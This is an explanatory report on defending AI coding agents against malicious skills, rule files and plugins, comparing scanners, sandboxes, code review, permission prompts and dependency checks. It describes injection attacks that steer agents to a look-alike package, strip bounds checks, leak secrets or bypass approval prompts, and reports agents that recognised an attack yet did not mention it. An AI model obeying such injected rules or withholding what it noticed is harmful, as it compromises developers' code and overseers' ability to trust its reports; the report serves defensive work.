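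SkillDetonate caught 97% of 150 synthetic malicious skills, with a false positive rate of 2%. It caught 87% of real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*, while the best static scanner caught 99%. But when Ji and colleagues disguised malicious skills without changing what they did, most install-time scanners missed them, while SkillDetonate's recall remained stable.

If 1% of skills were malicious and the 2% false positive rate held, SkillDetonate would raise about two false alarms for each real attack it caught. That is a far better ratio than the rule-file detector's.

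### Combining a sandbox with a language model

In a different use of a sandbox, Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 try each skill for up to five minutes with harmless sample data. They told the agent to skip dangerous steps and record what the skill had requested, so the test could expose a malicious skill without doing any harm. A group of language models then compared the record and the matches from pattern rules with the skill's stated purpose.

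The researchers gave the same models different evidence to see which parts helped:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Files, pattern matches and sandbox record | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record made the largest difference, helping the models catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. Pattern matches without the sandbox record unexpectedly lowered recall from 68% to 35%. Adding them to the sandbox record helped slightly, but the gain of five skills could be chance, since the researchers ran each test only once.

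The system can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence, as one false alarm shows. A skill for looking up research included instructions to install a program with a command from the program's maker, and it sent an access key to the service that needed it. The system's report described the installation command as harmless and said the sandbox had found no malware, but still gave the skill a score of 92 out of 100 and labeled it malicious.

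Five false alarms among 60 skills is a rate of about 8%. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about 9% of this system's alarms would be correct. The harmless labels are also uncertain, because two thirds of the harmless skills in the researchers' collection came from a public list they hadn't independently checked.

The system is also slow. The final analysis took a median of 109 seconds per skill, not counting the sandbox run. That might be acceptable for a marketplace that checks each new version once, but less so for a developer waiting to install a skill.

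A trial run can miss a harmful step that depends on a certain date, a particular request or an account that the sandbox doesn't have. Outside material that the bundle relies on can also change after the run, as the page behind AIR's test skill did.

Sandboxes are also poorly suited to finding instructions that weaken code. If a rule leads the agent to omit a bounds check, the agent opens the same files and contacts the same servers as it would otherwise, so a system that tracks sensitive data has nothing suspicious to record. Someone would have to inspect the code from the trial run, and the weakness might not appear in the task chosen.

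### SkillGate's filter at installation

SkillGate, the filter by Yang and colleagues, is designed to make a language-model judge cheap and fast enough to use at every installation. It sits between the agent and the source of its skills, and adding it takes a one-line change to the agent's settings. By default it intercepts the common `npx skills add` command, and it can also check material from MCP servers.

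SkillGate's filter first searches a skill for 530 patterns. If it finds none, it allows the skill without calling a language model. If it finds a match, it sends the matching passages, with up to 500 characters on either side, to a language model such as GPT-5.4-mini. The model rates the skill as safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence level. Depending on the answer, SkillGate allows the skill, warns the developer, sets the skill aside for a person to review, or blocks it.

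Yang and colleagues tested SkillGate on 1,650 skills, of which 9.1% were malicious. It caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, or about 17. Two existing scanners, ClawVet and SkillScanner, wrongly flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of the harmless skills.

Because 67% of the skills matched no pattern and the judge received only excerpts of the rest, SkillGate used 77% fewer input tokens than a judge given every file in full. The delay averaged about 0.8 seconds, with 0.14 seconds for skills that were not sent to the judge and 2.2 seconds for the others. SkillScanner with its own language model took 6.3 seconds. A developer would hardly notice SkillGate's delay compared with the time needed to download a skill.

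About 87% of SkillGate's alarms in the test were correct. If only 1% of skills were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 41% of its alarms would be correct. A company that installs a few skills a week could manage the false alarms, but SkillGate would still miss nearly one malicious skill in four.

A skill that matches no pattern never reaches the judge. The patterns cover techniques such as stealing credentials, running downloaded code and staying on a machine after a restart. A sentence that recommends an attacker's package, or describes input checks as clutter, would probably match none of them. Developers can send every skill to the judge instead, but then they lose much of the saving from filtering first.

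Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know SkillGate is in use and hasn't studied its rules. They published those rules as open source, so an attacker could read them.

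## Limiting what an installed bundle can do and checking the code it shaped

SkillGate let through nearly one malicious skill in four, so some developers will install a malicious bundle even if they scan everything. They can still limit what the agent does during a session and check the code it writes. Researchers have tested few of these controls, and much of the advice comes from vendors. One detailed example is *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, which the software company Red Hat published in August 2026.

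The table covers the controls that apply before or during a session.

| Control | Substituted package | Less secure code | Harmful commands | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of bundles | Keeps out unapproved bundles | Same | Same | Not measured |
| Code-owner review of rule files | Works if the reviewer questions the package | Works if the reviewer questions the advice | Works if the reviewer notices the command | Recommended by Red Hat, not measured |
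| Permission prompts | Works if the developer questions the installation | Little help | Works if the developer reads and rejects the command | Researchers have demonstrated ways around them |
| File and network sandbox | Limits the package only inside the sandbox | No help | Limits what commands can read, change and send | Partly demonstrated |
| Narrow credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Recommended, not measured |
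| Declared permissions for each skill | Little help | No help | Works only if the harness enforces them | Proposed |

### Allowlists and code-owner review

An organisation can list the bundles and marketplaces it has approved and, where the harness supports this, block the rest. This does not stop a malicious bundle that is already on the list. After someone discovers the problem, though, the organisation can remove the bundle from the list once instead of asking every developer to uninstall it.

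An approved plugin can also pass the model text that nobody approved. Red Hat describes such a flaw in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files in the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel meant for trusted hooks. Researchers at Pluto Security wrote five malicious files that looked like ordinary project conventions. All five got Claude Opus 4.6 to leak local secrets, though five chosen examples don't give a success rate. Anthropic closed the report on the grounds that the developer had already agreed to trust the folder.

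Code-owner review covers the files in a repository. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file assigns files to particular people, and a branch rule can require their approval before a change is merged. A team could cover its agents' instructions like this:

```
# CODEOWNERS
AGENTS.md            @example/agent-reviewers
CLAUDE.md            @example/agent-reviewers
SKILL.md             @example/agent-reviewers
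.claude/             @example/agent-reviewers
.github/CODEOWNERS   @example/agent-reviewers
```

The last line stops someone from quietly removing the other four. Red Hat recommends at least one approving reviewer for every change and two for sensitive files, with no exception for senior maintainers, whose accounts are the most valuable to an attacker. Review keeps one developer's bad download from reaching the whole team. It doesn't cover rule files or skills in a developer's home folder, because those never appear in a pull request.

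For skill files, Red Hat tells reviewers to look for instructions that go beyond the skill's purpose, send data out, demand obedience, or appear in places people skim, such as setup sections and examples. Red Hat claims that an injection has to do at least one of these things. That describes data theft reasonably well, but a calmly worded rule that names a package or calls input checks redundant may do none of them. Reviewers therefore also need to ask why a rule names a particular package and which safeguards it would remove.

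### Permission prompts

A permission prompt lets the developer stop a command before it runs. It is most useful when the command itself looks wrong, such as one that uploads a private key. An installation command at least shows the package's name. A prompt to approve an edit shows the new code, but a missing safeguard is easy to overlook.

One approval can cover far more than the developer expects. Claude Code, for example, uploaded a presentation under an earlier permission to run Python. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a more serious demonstration from December 2025, in which security researchers used a malicious skill to run working ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Red Hat cites a PromptArmor demonstration in which a malicious hook bypassed Claude Code's approval prompt and an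 injection then sent out the user's files.

These demonstrations show that confirmation prompts can fail, but they don't measure how often developers who read the prompts would stop an attack. Wang and colleagues turned confirmations off, and Zhu and colleagues excluded human approval from their experiments.

Asking the developer to approve every action would soon become impractical. In one of Zhu and colleagues' test projects, the agent made 52 tool calls for a single request. If a harness asked about half of them, a developer who made ten such requests a day would see 260 prompts a day. Someone who sees that many is likely to stop reading them (approval fatigue) or to grant a broad permission to avoid them.

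Zhu and colleagues suggest a light automatic check for routine edits and a stricter one before the agent runs configuration or test files. They also want the harness to stop the agent when it raises an alert, since a warning otherwise often comes during or after the attack. Both ideas fit their results, but they tested neither.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A file sandbox restricts which files a program can read or change, and a network sandbox restricts which outside addresses it can contact. If a skill's script tries to upload the developer's cloud credentials, a file sandbox that exposes only the project folder stops the script from reading them. If the credentials are in the project folder by mistake, a network sandbox can still stop the upload. Neither restriction depends on the model recognising the attack.

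Li, Wu and colleagues note that Claude Code now offers file and network isolation modes, so Red Hat's claim that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox is too broad. The same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's API but can have all of the user's local privileges in Claude Code. Developers therefore have to check their own setup, including whether its restrictions cover hooks and MCP servers, since these may start outside the agent's ordinary commands.

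Restrictions still have to allow the access an agent needs for its work, and an attacker may be able to use that access. An agent that installs dependencies needs to reach a package registry, which may also hold the attacker's package. An agent that edits a project needs to write to its folder, where the rule files usually are. A malicious skill could therefore use the kind of copying that Li, Cui and colleagues found to leave instructions that survive its removal, in a memory file or even a folder's name. Making rule files and agent settings read-only during ordinary work would close the most obvious route.

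Narrow credentials limit the damage when a harmful command gets through. For example, the agent might receive a token that can read one repository and expires after an hour, instead of the developer's full GitHub access. For releases, Red Hat recommends short-lived credentials tied to one repository and workflow, so there is no permanent publishing key to steal. It also advises giving automated jobs read-only access unless they need to write. A thief could still copy whatever the token can read, including private source code.

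### Why the finished code can still be dangerous

A sandbox protects the machine the agent works on. The code the agent writes will usually run somewhere else, such as on a company's web server, with different files, credentials and network access.

If the agent imports a malicious package while working in a sandbox, the package's hidden code may have nothing valuable to steal there. But the import line remains in the program, so when the company installs the program's dependencies on its server, the same code can reach customer records and database passwords. The sandbox also can't stop the agent from leaving out a bounds check, because an omission isn't an action it can block.

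The experiments by Sun and colleagues illustrate this. Their agents worked on the C and C++ tasks in containers without network access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its runs, and every attempt failed, but the agents still wrote vulnerable code. Sun and colleagues weren't testing the sandbox and had no malicious bundle, but the sandbox has the same limit whatever caused the insecure code.

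If the finished program can read only the records it needs, an attacker who exploits the missing check gets less data. This limits the harm from that weakness but doesn't make the code secure.

### Permissions that a skill declares in advance

If each skill had to list the access it needs, a harness could block everything else. For example, if a skill that formats data exports listed read access to the project folder and no network access, the harness would block any attempt to upload a file. A reviewer could also reject a text-formatting skill that listed cloud credentials.

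According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the Agent Skills specification doesn't require any runtime to enforce what a skill declares. They argue that this also makes sandboxes harder to judge, because users and auditing tools can't tell whether a sandbox's restrictions are adequate without knowing what the skill needs.

They contrast this with ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier way to extend OpenAI's chatbot. A plugin's manifest listed its allowed operations, the plugin's code ran on its provider's server, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Relatively few people used the system, partly because plugins required programming expertise to write and their fixed operations couldn't express complex procedures. OpenAI shut it down in April 2024. Strict declarations are technically possible, but they would remove some of the flexibility that made skills popular.

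Permission limits would be harder to enforce on text than on a bundled script. A harness can start a script with limited permissions, but a skill's instructions remain in the context with everything else. When the agent later runs a command, the harness can't reliably tell which text led to it. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't stop a rule from recommending an attacker's package or discouraging a safety check, because the agent needs no extra permission to write code that uses the package or omits the check.

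As a simpler measure, Red Hat suggests that plugin maintainers publish a list of the data their plugin reads and sends, and add tests for their promises, such as one that fails if a supposedly offline plugin contacts a server. This would help an honest maintainer catch mistakes, but a malicious one could publish a false list and tests that always pass.

### Following one substituted package through the checks

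Suppose a malicious rule file has led an agent to use numpy_hl, the look-alike that Wang and colleagues made of numpy. The developer asked for a short data-analysis script, and the result contains this line:

```python
import numpy_hl as np
```

The look-alike has the same functions as numpy, so the script produces the right answers, and the package's name is the only sign in the script that something is wrong.

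The first check is to list the dependencies that the change adds. Liu, Hsu and colleagues define *Deps*(*y*) as the set of package names in an agent's output *y*, taken from its import lines, installation commands and dependency files. Applied to the project before and after the change, the same idea gives a simple rule:

```
new packages = Deps(after) − Deps(before)

before: {pandas}
after:  {pandas, numpy_hl}
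new:    {numpy_hl}

Hold the change if any new package is not approved.
```

A rule that allows only approved packages can block numpy_hl even if nobody has identified it as malicious. Wang and colleagues refined their malicious text for numpy and then reused it for other packages by changing the names, so a list of forbidden packages would always lag behind the names an attacker could choose.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project installs, including the packages those packages depend on. It usually also records a hash, or fingerprint, of each one. If the agent didn't update the lockfile, a clean installation from it won't include numpy_hl, and the script will fail. If the agent did update it, every installation from it will include the malicious package, so the lockfile helps only if someone reviews the change.

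An approved registry can stop the attacker's package from being installed, as long as the developer's machine can't fall back on the public registry. The approved registry has to be selective, since an internal copy of everything on PyPI would include the attacker's package too. Blocking the package may be enough to get the agent to use the real one again. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Code often returned to numpy when the look-alike didn't load, although they didn't test an approved registry.

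Some organisations also wait several days before allowing a newly published package. Investigators caught the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages within two hours of upload, so even a one-day delay would have blocked both. The delay gives less protection against steering, because an attacker can publish an inconspicuous package, wait, and then release the rule file.

The table summarises how the checks would handle numpy_hl. It describes how they work, not measured detection rates.

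| Check | Catches numpy_hl when | Misses it when |
|---|---|---|
| Review of new dependencies | The reviewer compares the name with an approved list | The reviewer assumes it is an official variant of numpy |
| Lockfile | A clean installation uses a lockfile without the package | The agent has added the package and nobody reviews the change |
| Approved registry | The registry doesn't contain the package | The registry copies the whole public index |
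| Delay on new packages | Investigators remove the package before the delay ends | The attacker waits, or nobody investigates |
| Static analysis of the project's code | A rule reports unapproved imports | The tool looks only for dangerous operations in the script |
| Ordinary tests | The look-alike behaves differently from numpy | The look-alike gives the same results |
| Run in a monitored sandbox | The hidden code tries to read or send data during the run | The hidden code waits for a real server |

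Red Hat's sample settings for Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems in Python code, direct it to scan the project's `src` folder, so it wouldn't examine a package installed elsewhere. The line that imports the package is valid Python.

Testing is also risky because importing numpy_hl runs its hidden code, so the test machine should have no valuable credentials or unnecessary network access. Automated test systems often hold the tokens a project uses to publish its software, which makes them attractive to attackers.

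To catch the attack on httpx that Prompt Security demonstrated, reviewers have to check where a package comes from as well as its name. The attack changed the package's source but kept its name, so the list of new packages would be empty. The project's dependency file would show the attacker's address, and a lockfile might show a new source or hash. Allowing a machine to download packages only from the approved registry would block the attack.

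### Finding a missing safeguard

Static analysis can find some dangerous patterns in less secure code, which has no suspicious name to look up. Red Hat recommends the tools Bandit and Semgrep for problems such as code that runs user input as a command. A missing check is harder to judge, because the check may be unnecessary if another part of the program has already validated the input. Santos de Moura and colleagues relied on this argument in the malicious rule files they wrote.

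A security test runs the program with input designed to expose a weakness, such as a request for an item past the end of a list. A successful exploit shows that the program is vulnerable, but if the exploit fails, a different input might still work.

Santos de Moura and colleagues had a known crashing input for each task, because their benchmark used weaknesses that developers had already found and fixed. A team writing a new function has no such input and must guess what might go wrong. Fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs, can help, but it takes time to set up and run.

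One weakness can also hide another. In one of the web services that Sun and colleagues deliberately made insecure, missing access controls already exposed the stored data, so a test for poorly protected credentials didn't detect them. A team that fixes the first weakness without rerunning its other tests could wrongly conclude that the service is secure.

Asking the agent to review its own work takes fewer resources. Agents in the same study recognised the weakness in about 70% of the vulnerable code they were asked to review, and Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review stage after the agent finishes. They tested this only on vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms such a stage would raise. They also didn't measure whether the agents would have fixed the code correctly.

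Those reviews also took place without a malicious rule present. A reviewing agent that loads the same rule file may accept the same argument against checks. Running the review in a separate session without the bundle would be safer, though nobody appears to have measured how much this helps.

### Rule files written to improve security

The simplest countermeasure is to add instructions that ask for secure code. Sun and colleagues tested a one-line request to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. On the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results from 42% to 68% when similar code in the project was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when that code was secure. A gap of 32 percentage points therefore remained between the two versions of the same project.

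They also tested a warning not to copy bugs from existing code. With either instruction, the gap ranged from 11 to 32 percentage points across the five models, compared with 25 to 49 points without one. The general reminder narrowed the gap more for GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, while the warning narrowed it more for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

In the web-service test, the warning reduced the harm from insecure examples but also the benefit of secure ones, compared with an instruction to follow the existing code style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general rather than avoiding only the insecure parts.

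These results look better than those in *PRECEPT*, where a one-line reminder made no measurable difference and only guidance fitted to the code or task clearly helped. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a general reminder may work for common weaknesses in some agents but not for problems that require more specific knowledge. A reminder is easy to add, but a team should test it on its own agent before relying on it.

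None of these studies directly tested whether a security rule can defeat a malicious rule in the same context. Sun and colleagues studied the influence of insecure code and put security advice in the developer's request instead of a rule file. Santos de Moura and colleagues used malicious rule files but left out their benchmark's security reminder. Zhu and colleagues tested security rules against an attack in a configuration or test file, and found more warnings but no clear fall in successful attacks.

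The closest test is the one on chat assistants with an insecure preference stored in memory. A security reminder made ChatGPT's code vulnerable less often, but also less likely to work. A good instruction can therefore partly counteract a bad one, at least in that setting.

It is hard to predict whether an agent will follow a security rule that conflicts with a malicious one. Both can have the same message role, and Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either of two conflicting rules. An attacker can also try to make the agent ignore security advice in advance. One of the forceful files in Santos de Moura and colleagues' experiment told the agent to give no weight to code comments that recommended a bounds check. A security rule may still be worth having, but it can't replace a control that works regardless of what the model does.

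### Making agents name the files that shaped a change

Santos de Moura and colleagues want vendors to make agents use their final message to name every rule file that shaped a change and report any suspicions about those files. This would help a reviewer find out where an unusual package came from. It would also reveal a rule to leave out checks, which a reader of the finished code might never suspect.

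It is difficult to establish which files shaped the code. A harness can list the files it loaded, but the only indication of which ones mattered is the model's output, and a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what influenced it. An agent that recognises an attack may also not mention it. In one experiment, agents didn't mention the attack in most of the sessions where their reasoning called the file an attack.

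Disclosure can make a malicious instruction seem more legitimate. In most of Wang and colleagues' successful attacks on Claude Code, the agent described the attacker's package as a project requirement. A reviewer who reads that the project's rules require numpy_hl may be reassured. The message needs to identify the file and line so the reviewer can check who added the rule and why.

In a more dependable version, the harness could record every instruction file it loads, without involving the model. It would list each file's source, hash, message role and time of loading, and attach this list to the proposed change. After discovering a malicious bundle, a company could find all the code written while the bundle was in the context. Li, Cui and colleagues are already discussing with vendors how to make context assembly more transparent and reduce the number of sources.

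Such a log would show that the agent was given a file, but not whether the file changed the code. To estimate the file's effect, someone would have to run the task several times with it and several times without it. That is reasonable after a serious incident but impractical for every edit. The log would also come too late to prevent a harmful command.

Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to study monitors that read the agent's reasoning during a session and stop the session when the agent questions a rule file. This could keep an agent from following a file it already suspects. The monitors would miss agents that never become suspicious, and they would need access to reasoning that some products show only in summary.

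### What the controls cost

Most of these controls need a person's attention. Red Hat points out that agents have made code much faster to write, which moves the bottleneck to reviewing it. Requiring a second reviewer for every change can feel excessive on a small project, and a volunteer who maintains one alone may not have a second reviewer. Limiting the strictest review to instruction files, new dependencies and security-sensitive code would take less work, but it would make a subtle weakness elsewhere easier to miss.

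Other controls block legitimate work. A network sandbox that stops an upload may also stop an agent from reading documentation or downloading test data. Each exception makes the agent more useful but gives an attacker another possible route. An approved registry creates a queue of requests for new packages, and somebody has to update the approved versions. A delay on new releases can hold back urgent security fixes, so the team needs a quick way to make exceptions, and somebody must review those exceptions too.

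Security tests also need maintenance. Sun and colleagues had to split existing tests that reported only the first weakness they found, make the criteria consistent, and inspect results by hand. A company would have to repeat some of this work as its programs changed.

Zhu and colleagues measured one of these drawbacks in tests of Codex with GPT-5.4. They recorded how often the agent completed the task and how often it did so without the attack succeeding.

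| Instructions given to the agent | Task completed | Completed without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No skills or rules | 64.3% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary skills | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary skills and security rules | 57.2% | 41.2% |

Adding security rules to ordinary skills didn't reduce the share of tasks the agent completed, but the agent did best on both measures with no skills or rules at all. The skills came from public repositories and may not have suited the tasks, so a well-chosen skill could still be worth its risk. But a developer who removes unneeded skills may get more work done as well as reduce their exposure.
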